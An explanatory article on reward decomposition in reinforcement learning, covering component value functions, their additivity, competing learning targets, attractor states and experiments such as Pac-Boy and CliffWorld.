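# Reward decomposition in reinforcement learning: learning a separate value function for each reward component

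## What does it mean to learn a separate value for each part of a reward?

Reward decomposition is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and designers often calculate it by adding up several other numbers. In Lunar Lander, a common test problem, the agent must set a spacecraft down on a pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists the terms of the Lunar Lander reward: a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, penalties for firing the main and side engines, and smaller terms for staying upright, nearing the pad, keeping speed low and touching down on both legs. A conventional agent receives only the sum and learns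 one estimate of how much reward is still to come. With reward decomposition, the agent receives the terms separately and learns one estimate for each.

Each term is a *reward component*, and the weighted sum of all the components is the *composite reward*. The agent must pick one action at a time, so it adds its separate estimates together before choosing.

Researchers learn a separate value for each part of a reward for two reasons. The first is to speed up learning. A single part often depends on only a few features of the situation, so its value may be easier to learn than the value of the whole. The second is to explain the agent's behavior, including for debugging. When a car in a racing game swerves, one overall value doesn't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use this example in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning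 via Reward Decomposition* to motivate keeping the parts separate.

### States, actions and values

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel and can take either of two routes. On the short route, it receives a reward of −3 for a toll at the first step and 10 for the delivery at the second. The long route has no toll, but the robot receives −1 at each of the first two steps and 10 for the delivery at the third.

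The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines in the standard way. The process has a set of *states* (here, the places where the robot can be), a set of *actions* (here, the routes it can choose), a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, either a fixed action or a probability for each action.

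Most agents value a later reward less than an earlier one. They multiply it by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) explain in *Horde* that discounting by γ amounts to a constant probability of 1 − γ, at each step, that everything stops and no more reward comes. At γ = 0.9, the robot plans as though each step had a one-in-ten chance of being the last.

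The *Q-value* of an action is the expected discounted total of reward after the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy π:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

Here s is the state, a the action, R the reward, and 𝔼 the average over random outcomes. Nothing is random in the robot's world, so there is nothing to average. The short route is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, and the long route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The long route is slightly better, but a small reduction in γ reverses the order. At γ = 0.85, the short route is worth 5.5 and the long one about 5.4.

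There is a second way to get the same numbers. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next. This is the *Bellman equation*, and for a fixed policy that picks action π(s′) in the next state s′ it reads

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

where P is the probability of each next state. One step along the long route, the robot still has a cost of 1 and then the delivery ahead of it, worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. So the long route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from the depot, as before. For the best possible policy, the term Q(s′, π(s′)) becomes the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′. An agent that knows these optimal Q-values has no more planning to do: in each state it takes the action with the highest one.

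### Learning the values by trial and error

An agent usually starts without knowing the rewards or the probabilities. It keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. (Where there are too many states to list, a neural network takes the place of the table.) In *Q-learning*, an agent that took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in s′ makes the correction

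$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. In a deterministic environment, α can be 1, so the new evidence replaces the old estimate.

Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at zero and travels the long route three times. After the first trip, its estimates for the three steps are −1, −1 and 10, which reflect only the immediate rewards. On the second trip, the middle estimate becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but the depot estimate falls to −1.9 because it is updated before the middle one. The depot estimate doesn't reach 6.2 until the third trip, because the effect of the delivery reward moves back only one step per trip.

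By then the robot may have stopped taking the other route. Two trips along the short route are enough to bring its estimate to the correct value of 6, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will not return to a route it estimates at −1.9. It would keep taking the worse route forever. To avoid this, learning agents *explore*. A common scheme, ε-greedy, has the agent take a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

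Q-learning also differs from the other basic algorithm, *Sarsa*, in how it handles exploration. Sarsa is named for the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its correction has the same form as Q-learning's, but it replaces the maximum over next actions with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Sarsa therefore estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration, while Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, regardless of which actions the agent takes while learning.

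The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa can change which route the robot prefers. Suppose that one step along the long route, the robot can also drop the parcel, which ends the trip with no further reward, and that exploration makes it do so one time in ten. Q-learning still gives the long route a value of 6.2. Under Sarsa, the value one step along is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 on average, so the long route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 5.48 from the depot, and the short route now has the higher value. Both values for the long route are correct, but for different policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook on the field.

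### Why the component values add up

The composite reward is a weighted sum of m components, R(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s,a), where wᵢ is the weight on component Rᵢ. The *component value* Qᵢ(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of component i when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The agent chooses its actions using the *composite value*, which is the weighted sum of the component values, Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a).

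For any fixed policy, the composite value equals the ordinary Q-value of the composite reward. The proof takes one line:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_{i}w_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_i(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_{i}w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The first step writes the reward as its components. The second regroups the terms and uses the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. (With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the infinite sums cause no trouble.)

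*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that linearity of expectation holds even for quantities that depend on one another. This matters because reward components are rarely independent. For example, a lander that burns more fuel may crash less often, but the separate values for fuel and crashes still add up exactly to their combined value. Linearity doesn't restrict the form of each component much either. MacGlashan and colleagues note that each can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes, as long as the composite reward adds them up.

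The theorem requires all the components to share one policy and one discount factor. The policy does not have to be a good one. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) derives the same equality for an agent that acts completely at random. The equality fails if each component value assumes whatever later behaviour would be best for that component alone, since the agent can follow only one course of action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) states that the return splits in the same way as the reward if the components share the same discount factor γ.

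Each component value also satisfies its own Bellman equation, with Rᵢ in place of R, so an agent can learn it with the algorithm it already uses. MacGlashan and colleagues give the neural network m outputs instead of one and apply the algorithm's usual correction to each output, using that component's reward. When the algorithm needs the composite value to improve the policy, they take the weighted sum of the outputs. This makes the prediction problem harder, because the network must learn m quantities instead of one.

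Because the weights are outside the expectations, a designer can change them and recompute the composite value of the *same* policy without any new learning. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the designer cannot use this new value to predict what will happen once the agent has retrained and adapted its behaviour to the new weights.

### The robot's two routes, component by component

Give the robot two reward components, delivery and travel, each with weight 1. Travel covers both the toll and the running costs. With γ = 0.9 the component values at the depot are:

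| | Delivery | Travel | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Long route | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 | 6.2 |

The robot takes the longer route because it gains 1.1 on travel and loses only 0.9 on delivery, a difference of 0.2 in the composite values. The robot earns the same 10 for the delivery on either route, but a component value depends on when a reward arrives as well as its size, so one extra step of discounting lowers the delivery value from 9 to 8.1.

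Using two columns also makes it easier to see what the robot has learned during its three training trips along the long route. After the second trip, its travel estimate at the depot is already correct at −1.9, while its delivery estimate is still zero. After the third, the delivery estimate reaches 8.1. A single-valued learner passes through the same totals, −1.9 and then 6.2, but the total after the second trip doesn't show that the robot has finished learning about travel and has yet to learn about the delivery.

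If the designer halves the weight on travel, the composite values become 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 for the short route and 8.1 − 0.95 = 7.15 for the long one, so the preference flips to the short route. The break-even weight is about 0.82. These figures hold without retraining because the robot makes no more decisions once it has set out. In a problem with later choices, a new weight could change those choices too, and the old component values would then describe behaviour the robot no longer follows.

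The component values also add up to the total for the clumsy robot, which drops its parcel one time in ten. On the long route, its delivery value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.29 and its travel value is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (−1) = −1.81. Their sum is 5.48, the same value that Sarsa found. The totals would also stay the same if a designer counted the toll under delivery instead of travel.

### How the idea developed

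The first work along these lines aimed to speed up learning. In 1994, Karlsson described agents whose modules each learned a separate subgoal, in parallel and independently. Each module could ignore any part of the state irrelevant to its subgoal, which drastically reduced learning time. But because no module covered the whole task, the agent's performance depended on how it combined their outputs. Karlsson also suggested basing the first division into modules on the reward function, since that is the only information the agent has about the task at the start.

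Two papers from 2003 gave the idea its modern form. Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, presented GM-Sarsa(0), an algorithm that finds approximate solutions to problems with several goals. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. Every subagent reports its Q-values for every available action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars preferred this to designs in which subagents only recommend an action. With the full list of Q-values, the arbitrator can compare how bad the alternatives are for each subagent and find a compromise that was no subagent's first choice. They also showed that the combined agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents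 learn by Sarsa, but not if each runs Q-learning on its own reward.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, treat these two methods as equivalent. Their version of a test problem from Sprague and Ballard shows why splitting appealed to people who wanted fast learning. A bunny on a grid of 25 squares must find food and avoid a wolf. The positions of all three make 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module that tracks only the bunny and the food has 625 states, and a wolf module that tracks only the bunny and the wolf has another 625. But the bunny's moves also depend on where the wolf is, so the food module cannot predict them exactly, and its values only approximate the component values in the theorem. Laroche and colleagues raise this objection to Sprague and Ballard's method, and add that Russell and Zimdars avoided the problem only by giving every subagent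 the full state.

Horde, the 2011 system of Sutton and colleagues, also learns many value functions in parallel, but their rewards need not add up to an overall reward. Its many small learners, called demons, each have their own policy and their own reward, which can be any signal worth predicting. In a game, for instance, a demon with a reward of 1 per move learns how many moves are left. Sutton and colleagues ran Horde on a mobile robot with many sensors, aiming to learn general knowledge about the world.

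In 2017 van Seijen, Laroche and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba in Montreal applied the method to a single task again. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a network with one output head per reward component. In one task, the agent collects fruit on a grid with ten possible fruit locations, and they made one component for each location. To estimate a component's value, the agent needs to know little more than its own position and whether the fruit at that location is present. They wanted values simple enough to learn quickly, and accepted in advance that the resulting policy might not be optimal.

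Explanation was the last of these uses for reward decomposition to appear. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) were, by their own account, the first to study it for that purpose. They had in mind agents like those for the video game Dota 2, whose reward sums more than ten quantities such as kills, deaths and net worth, and they proposed comparing two actions by their component values. Explanation requires more accurate component values than speed does. An agent built for speed can still act well with inaccurate values, but an explanation made from them would be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues, at Sony AI, later applied the method to helping engineers find out why an agent is failing to learn. The component values are also the numbers that the agent adds up when it chooses an action. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which builds on reward decomposition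 too, says that part of the method's appeal is that it avoids some of the worries about methods that rationalise an agent's behaviour after the fact.

### Other ways of splitting a value

Several related methods also break a value into a sum. In multi-agent learning, each part of the sum belongs to a small group out of many cooperating agents, whereas reward decomposition concerns a single agent. The algorithms still carry over. Juozapaitis and colleagues took two of their learning rules from multi-agent work and replaced the agents with reward components. Temporal decomposition, the subject of the paper by Towers and colleagues, splits a value by *when* the reward arrives. The robot's long route becomes −1, −0.9 and 8.1, one number per step, with no record of which component each came from. Hierarchical methods such as Dietterich's MAXQ divide the task into subtasks that call one another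 like subroutines in a program, and add up the subtasks' values, whereas the components of a reward all apply throughout the task.

Two other lines of research use almost the same mathematics as the additivity theorem. Successor features are expected discounted totals of features that describe the world. Researchers can weight and add them to get a policy's value under a new reward, and use them mainly to transfer learning from one task to another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate because nobody has decided how to trade them off, so it typically learns a set of policies, one for each weighting. In reward decomposition, the designer has already fixed the weights, and the agent learns a single policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

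## Which future behaviour should each component value assume?

Component values add up to the composite value only if they all describe the same policy. Any policy will do for the theorem, so the designer still has to choose one, and the choice enters every learning step. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives rᵢ from component i and lands in s′, it makes the correction

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma F_i-Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

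where Fᵢ is the agent's estimate of how much component i will still bring from s′ onwards. That amount depends on what the agent does next. Researchers have tried four assumptions about this, and each gives a different learning rule, or *target*:

| Target | Future term Fᵢ | What Qᵢ converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Local-greedy | $\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$ | The most of component i that any policy could collect |
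| Overall-greedy | $Q_i(s',a^{+})$, where $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest composite value in s′ | What component i brings under the policy that is best for the composite reward |
| On-policy | $Q_i(s',a_{\text{next}})$, where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent really takes next | What component i brings under the agent's training behaviour, exploration included |
| Random-policy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$, where n is the number of actions | What component i brings if every later action is random |

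HRA uses the local-greedy target in its basic form. Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning), which uses the overall-greedy target. Laroche and colleagues call the local-greedy rule egocentric planning, the overall-greedy rule empathic planning and the random-policy rule agnostic planning.

The convergence results in the last column are for agents that store their values in a table. They also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state and to shrink its learning rate so that the rates sum to infinity but their squares sum to a finite number.

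The targets also differ in how much of the state each component value needs as input. Under the local-greedy and random-policy targets, the assumed next action does not depend on the other components, so an agent can learn the value of one fruit from its own position and that fruit alone. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem of van Seijen and colleagues that, in this case, the values converge as long as each component's inputs are enough to predict its own next inputs. Under the overall-greedy and on-policy targets, the next action depends on all the components, so each component value needs the full state to be exact, which loses much of the efficiency that makes splitting the reward attractive.

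### Two goals and an agent that waits

A small problem from Laroche and colleagues shows how much the targets can differ. An agent can stay where it is, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2, and the episode ends when it reaches either goal. Suppose that each goal is worth 1 and has its own reward component, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to a goal scores 1 under every target, because the episode then ends. The targets differ only in the value they give to staying put for one step.

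With the local-greedy target, the value for goal 1 assumes that the agent will go to goal 1 on the next step, so staying is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value for goal 2 assumes that the agent will go to goal 2, which adds another 0.9. The composite value of staying is 1.8, so the agent stays. It faces the same values on every later step, so it keeps staying and never collects anything. The true value of waiting one step is 0.9, since the agent can reach only one of the goals.

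The table gives the value of staying, computed with each of the four targets. The on-policy row is for an agent that takes a random action one time in ten and breaks the tie between the goals in favour of goal 1.

| Target | Value from goal 1 | Value from goal 2 | Composite value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-greedy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Overall-greedy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| On-policy | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
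| Random-policy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Only the local-greedy agent prefers staying to a goal worth 1. In each of the other rows, the two parts sum to the correct value of staying for some policy that an agent could follow, but the rows divide the credit very differently. The overall-greedy target gives goal 2 nothing, because the agent will never go there. The on-policy target gives it 0.03, because an exploring agent sometimes ends up there by accident. The random-policy target splits the credit evenly, although the agent will go straight to goal 1.

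### Why the local-greedy target overestimates

The local-greedy agent takes a maximum for each component and then adds, whereas it ought to add first and then take the maximum. Let a⁺ be the action with the highest composite value in s′. For every component, the maximum over actions is at least as large as the value of a⁺ in particular. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$\sum_i w_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s',a^{+})\;=\;\max_{a'}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

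The left side is the value the local-greedy agent assigns to s′, and the right side is the most it could get there with a single action. The two are equal only if one action is best for every component, so the overestimate is largest where different components have different best actions. The weights must not be negative, which a designer can ensure by putting a penalty's minus sign into the component itself. The overestimate then spreads through the Bellman equation to every earlier state from which the agent can reach s′.

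No policy can collect more of component i than a policy that is optimal for component i alone. The weighted sum of separately optimal component values is therefore an upper bound on the optimal composite value, as Vora and Zhang (2025) prove in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*. For a lower bound, they combine the maximum value of one component with the minimum values of all the others.

Vora and Zhang use these bounds to discard bad actions before learning starts. In the two-goal problem, the upper bound on staying is 1.8, which is too loose to discard anything. They tighten such bounds by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to the composite, with a single maximum over actions. Each round multiplies the bound on staying by 0.9. After six rounds it is 0.96, which is below the guaranteed value of 1 for going to a goal, so the agent can discard staying. The local-greedy sum is valid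 as an upper bound, but an agent makes a mistake if it treats the sum as the value it will actually receive.

Overestimation can also make an agent pass up a good compromise. Vora and Zhang use an enlarged version of a grid from Russell and Zimdars in which the agent collects dollars and euros. Some cells pay 1.0 in one currency, others pay 0.6 in each, and reaching any of them ends the episode. If the composite reward counts both currencies, a cell that pays both is worth 1.2. But the local-greedy dollar value assumes the agent will go on to a dollar cell, and the euro value assumes it will go on to a euro cell. At γ = 0.9, two payments of 1.0 that arrive four steps later add up to 1.31, so the agent would pass up 1.2 available immediately for two payments it can't both collect.

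### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call the starting state of the two-goal problem an *attractor*. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, staying scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent stays whenever

$$\gamma>\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2}\quad\text{and}\quad\gamma>\frac{r_2}{r_1+r_2}$$

For equal goals the threshold is 0.5. Laroche and colleagues compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the fabled donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Unlike the donkey, the agent can get stuck even when one goal is better. With goals worth 3 and 1 the threshold is 0.75, so at γ = 0.9 the agent still prefers staying (3.6) to moving to the better goal (3). Adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve the problem either.

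In general, a state s is an attractor if

$$\max_{a}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)\;<\;\gamma\sum_i w_i\max_{a}Q_i(s,a)$$

where the Qᵢ are local-greedy values and a ranges over the actions other than staying put. The right side is the value the agent would assign to staying for one step. Laroche and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when a local-greedy agent would stay if it could. The agent need not stand still, however. It may wander around a group of similar states without ever finishing a goal, or it may have no way of staying and so leave the attractor after all.

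Attractors are easy to find in navigation tasks. Suppose an agent has a wall to its south and one fruit two squares away in each of the other three directions. If it moves towards one fruit, that fruit is worth γ and the other two, now three squares away, are worth γ³ each. If it walks into the wall, all three fruits stay two squares away and are worth γ² each. The agent prefers the wall when 3γ² > γ + 2γ³. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0, which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, walking into the wall is worth 2.43 and moving towards a fruit is worth 2.36.

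Laroche and colleagues give two conditions that rule out attractors. One is that every component is *progressive*, meaning that no action is worse for it than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, with one component for each job's progress. Navigation does not, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. The condition also fails in any task that can end while some goals are unfinished.

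The other condition, a limit on γ, applies to deterministic problems in which the agent can undo every action and no reward is negative. Suppose the components are grouped by the action that is best for each, with V the total value behind the strongest action and W the total behind the rest. Staying scores γ(V + W). Taking the strongest action scores at least V + γ²W, because the agent can then step back, which delays the remaining rewards by at most two steps. Moving is therefore at least as good as staying when V ≥ γW. With n actions, W can't exceed (n − 1)V, so a discount factor of at most 1/(n − 1) is always low enough. For an agent that moves in four directions, that is 1/3. If one of the four directions is a wall, only three can lead to goals and the limit rises to 1/2, as in the case of the three fruits.

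Both conditions guarantee only that the agent keeps making progress, so it may still follow a poor policy. A low discount factor also reduces the value of distant rewards. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten moves away is worth 0.0003, compared with 0.39 at γ = 0.9.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested three of the targets in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 squares, and at the start of each game every square except the player's has a 50% chance of holding a fruit, which gives 37.5 fruits on average. The player gets +1 for each fruit and −10 for each contact with either of two randomly moving ghosts. The game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A player that moves at random scores about −80. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many for a table. With one component per fruit location and one per ghost, each fruit component needs only 76 states (the player's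 position) and each ghost component needs 76² = 5,776 (the positions of the player and the ghost).

With γ = 0.9, the local-greedy agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. It evaded ghosts perfectly but made no other progress, and it scored barely better than a conventional Q-learner with a linear value function and the same inputs. This behaviour is the attractor described by the theory, and it occurred in a game that was not designed to produce one. With γ = 0.4, the local-greedy agent played almost optimally. A conventional deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a single value, stayed well below the best score and still occasionally ran into ghosts.

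The random-policy agent, at γ = 0.9, did fairly well but rarely ate all the fruit. This target cannot create attractors because it takes no maximum over actions. However, its values assume that the agent will move at random after its next action, so they overstate the risk of colliding with a ghost some distance away. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which such an agent would avoid because a random walker would probably fall off. Choosing the best action by these values guarantees only an improvement on random play. Van Seijen and colleagues nevertheless found that the target gives good, if not optimal, policies in many navigation problems, and HRA did better with it than with the local-greedy target in their fruit-collecting task.

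The overall-greedy agent came close to optimal play at γ = 0.9 after only 10 of the 50 training periods, although it too had some trouble with the last few fruits. Each component saw only its own small part of the state, so the agent could not work out exactly which action the components together would favour next. Laroche and colleagues have no proof of convergence for partial states, but they report that this target never failed to converge in their experiments.

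Without noise, the local-greedy agent with the low discount factor trained slightly faster than the overall-greedy one and finished games about 20 turns sooner. Pac-Boy suits a short-sighted agent because going to the nearest fruit is close to the best plan. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every component's reward at every step, the overall-greedy agent did better than the local-greedy one, even when the variance of its noise was 100 times larger. At γ = 0.4, a fruit six moves away is worth about 0.01, no more than the standard deviation of the weaker noise, so the local-greedy agent could consistently detect only nearby fruits. Raising γ to let it detect more distant fruits would have brought back the attractors.

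### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues built CliffWorld, a grid small enough that they could compute the exact component values and compare them with the learned ones. The reward has four components: cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), treasures (+1 for one and +15 for the other) and monsters. The monster penalty is −20 in the paper's main text but −2 in the caption of its map, a discrepancy that hardly matters because the result depends on the gold and the treasure. The episode ends at a cliff, a monster or a treasure, but not at the gold. The best policy is to skirt the cliffs, avoid the monster and take the larger treasure.

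They trained three agents with a discount factor of 0.99, one each with the overall-greedy target (drQ), the on-policy target and the local-greedy target (HRA). Each agent used a linear network for every component, with its grid cell as the only input, which is equivalent to a table. At intervals during training, they computed the exact component values of the policy each agent would follow without exploration, and averaged the absolute differences from the learned values. The overall-greedy and on-policy agents learned the optimal policy, and their errors fell to nearly zero. HRA's errors remained large, and it did not learn to reach the treasure.

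In the cell directly below the treasure, HRA instead kept moving right, into the wall, until the episode ended. It did so because, although all three agents had similar values for the treasure, HRA's values also included gold for every action except the one that took the treasure. Its gold value assumed that the agent would go on to fetch the gold, while its treasure value assumed that it would turn round and take the treasure. Each plan was possible separately, but taking the treasure ends the episode, so the agent can't collect gold afterwards.

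The pull is strong. At γ = 0.99, bumping into the wall once reduces the treasure's value from 15 to 14.85. If a gold bar were ten moves away, it would add 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9, so bumping into the wall would score about 24, compared with 15 for heading to the treasure. The agent doesn't set off for the gold either, presumably for the same reason as the agent among the three fruits, since moving towards the gold takes it further from the treasure.

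Juozapaitis and colleagues ran this test in one small world, with a discount factor that favours attractors. With a lower discount factor, HRA might well have taken the treasure, as it ate the fruit in Pac-Boy. But its gold value would still have been based on a trip that the agent never makes, and would have misled anyone who used it to explain the agent's behaviour. The HRA agent also failed in their Lunar Lander experiments, where it preferred crashing to landing.

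### Exploration leaves traces in on-policy values

Russell and Zimdars's subagents had to use Sarsa rather than Q-learning to reach the best overall policy. Simpkins and Isbell explain that Q-learning updates a component's value as though that component will choose all later actions, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the agent as a whole takes. With Sarsa, all the values therefore assume the same behaviour and can validly be added.

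That behaviour includes exploration. If the agent keeps taking a random action with probability ε, it converges to the best policy that includes those random actions, and each component value is correct for that policy. In CliffWorld, ε fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during training and then stayed there. With four possible moves, an agent beside a cliff would step off it by accident about once in 40 moves, which lowers the reward by 0.25 per move on average. Designers usually switch exploration off after training, so the agent never falls, but the cliff component's value still includes the penalty for accidental falls.

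Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that lowering ε further doesn't solve the problem. An explanation compares the agent's chosen action with the ones it rejected, and the agent has to keep trying the rejected actions to learn accurate values for them. Their results suggest that the distortion can be small. In CliffWorld, the on-policy agent had almost no error when they measured it against the policy without exploration, and beside the treasure its component values looked much the same as drQ's. The distortion matters more where a single random action can be disastrous, as with the delivery robot that drops its parcel one time in ten.

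### What the proofs cover for the overall-greedy target

The overall-greedy target separates the policy that the values describe from the policy that gathers the experience. The agent can explore freely, but every update uses a⁺, the action it would take if it were not exploring. In each step of drQ, the agent observes the next state s′, adds up the component values of each action there, and finds a⁺, the action with the highest total. It then updates each component's value towards that component's reward plus γ times its value for a⁺ in s′.

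The weighted sum of these updates is

$$\sum_i w_i\left[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^{+})\right]=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

which is ordinary Q-learning on the composite reward r. Laroche and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to show that the composite value can settle only at the solution of the Bellman equation for the best policy, provided that every component sees the full state. The existing convergence proofs for Q-learning then apply to the composite value.

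Q-learning's convergence guarantees don't apply to the individual components. The proof relies on each update shrinking, on average, the distance to the correct values by at least a constant factor. A drQ update to one component has no such property early in training, because the action a⁺ depends on all the components and can change whenever any of them changes. Errors in two components can also cancel out in the sum, so a correct composite value doesn't guarantee correct components.

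Juozapaitis and colleagues closed this gap in 2019 by showing that, after a finite number of updates, each component's update starts to shrink the distance to that component's correct values for the optimal policy. Once the errors in the composite value are smaller than the difference in value between the best action and the next best, a⁺ stops changing. From then on, drQ evaluates one fixed policy separately for each component, and convergence for that problem is well understood.

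The theorem must be applied carefully when two policies are equally good. In the two-goal problem, staying has a composite value of 0.9 whichever goal the agent prefers, but the component value is 0.9 for the preferred goal and 0 for the other. If the agent's preference kept switching as its estimates fluctuated, its composite value would be stable but its component values would not. A fixed tie-breaking rule does not help while small errors keep the estimates from being exactly equal.

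Several groups contributed to the overall-greedy target. Kok and Vlassis published the update rule in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents, without a clear guarantee of convergence. In 2017, Laroche and colleagues presented it for a single agent as a novel method inspired by the Sarsa algorithms of 2003, and showed that its solution is optimal. Juozapaitis and colleagues present theirs as the first proof for a convergent algorithm of this kind. They extended the 2017 result by proving that each component converges, which an explanation also requires. Their proof covers only the tabular case. For larger problems they use a neural network version, drDQN, in which a slowly updated copy of the network selects a⁺, and they support it with experiments but no theorem.

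### Later generalisations

Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the composite value converges to the optimum for a broader family of algorithms, in which all components use the overall-greedy next action. The agent can store each component value on its own transformed scale, such as a logarithmic one. This helps when rewards differ greatly in size, as in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where they range from 10 to 5,000. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so one component collects the positive rewards and another collects the negative ones.

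Fatemi and Tavakoli also write that an individual component value has no meaning of its own, such as the expected total of that component's reward. This seems to contradict the drQ theorem. They are right that a component value doesn't solve the Bellman equation for the best policy on that component alone, since the agent isn't following that policy. It also doesn't describe any single policy while a⁺ is still changing. But in the simple case without transformed scales, their rule is the same as drQ's, and each value ends up as the expected total of its component's reward under the optimal policy.

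MacGlashan and colleagues applied the shared-policy idea to soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses the actions and others estimate their value. All the component values assume that the next action comes from the current policy, which is deliberately somewhat random. The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for this randomness, which the researchers treat as one more reward component.

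MacGlashan and colleagues also encountered the opposite of the max-sum problem in soft actor-critic, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Suppose one network values two components at 5 and 1, and the other values them at 2 and 5. The totals are 6 and 7, so the algorithm would use 6. Taking the lower value for each component separately gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is well below both totals. They got better results by using all the component values from the network with the lower total.

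Robotics researchers were still building on HRA in 2026. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a value network with one head for the overall task and one for grasping, each with its own target, and trains the robot's policies on weighted combinations of the two. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) extends the additivity proof to components that end at different times. Its value for a set of intermediate goals is a sum with one term per goal, and each term stops counting reward once the agent reaches that goal.

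The choice of target matters so much only because the agent adds the values together. In Arbi-Q, an algorithm by Simpkins and Isbell, a separate learner instead selects one module at each step, and the agent takes that module's preferred action. On the bunny-and-wolf problem, Arbi-Q learned equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning. However, the designer has to write an additional reward function for the learner that selects the module.

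## Does splitting the reward make learning faster or better?

Component values can be much simpler than the value of the whole, as in the fruit-collection task that van Seijen and colleagues used to test HRA. At the start of each episode, five of ten possible locations on a 10 × 10 grid hold a fruit. The agent gets 1 for each fruit, and the episode ends when it has eaten all five or after 300 steps. A single value function must cover about 64,000 combinations of the agent's position and the remaining fruits. Under a target that ignores the other components, the value function for one fruit covers only 200 combinations (100 positions, with the fruit present or gone), which makes 2,000 for all ten fruits.

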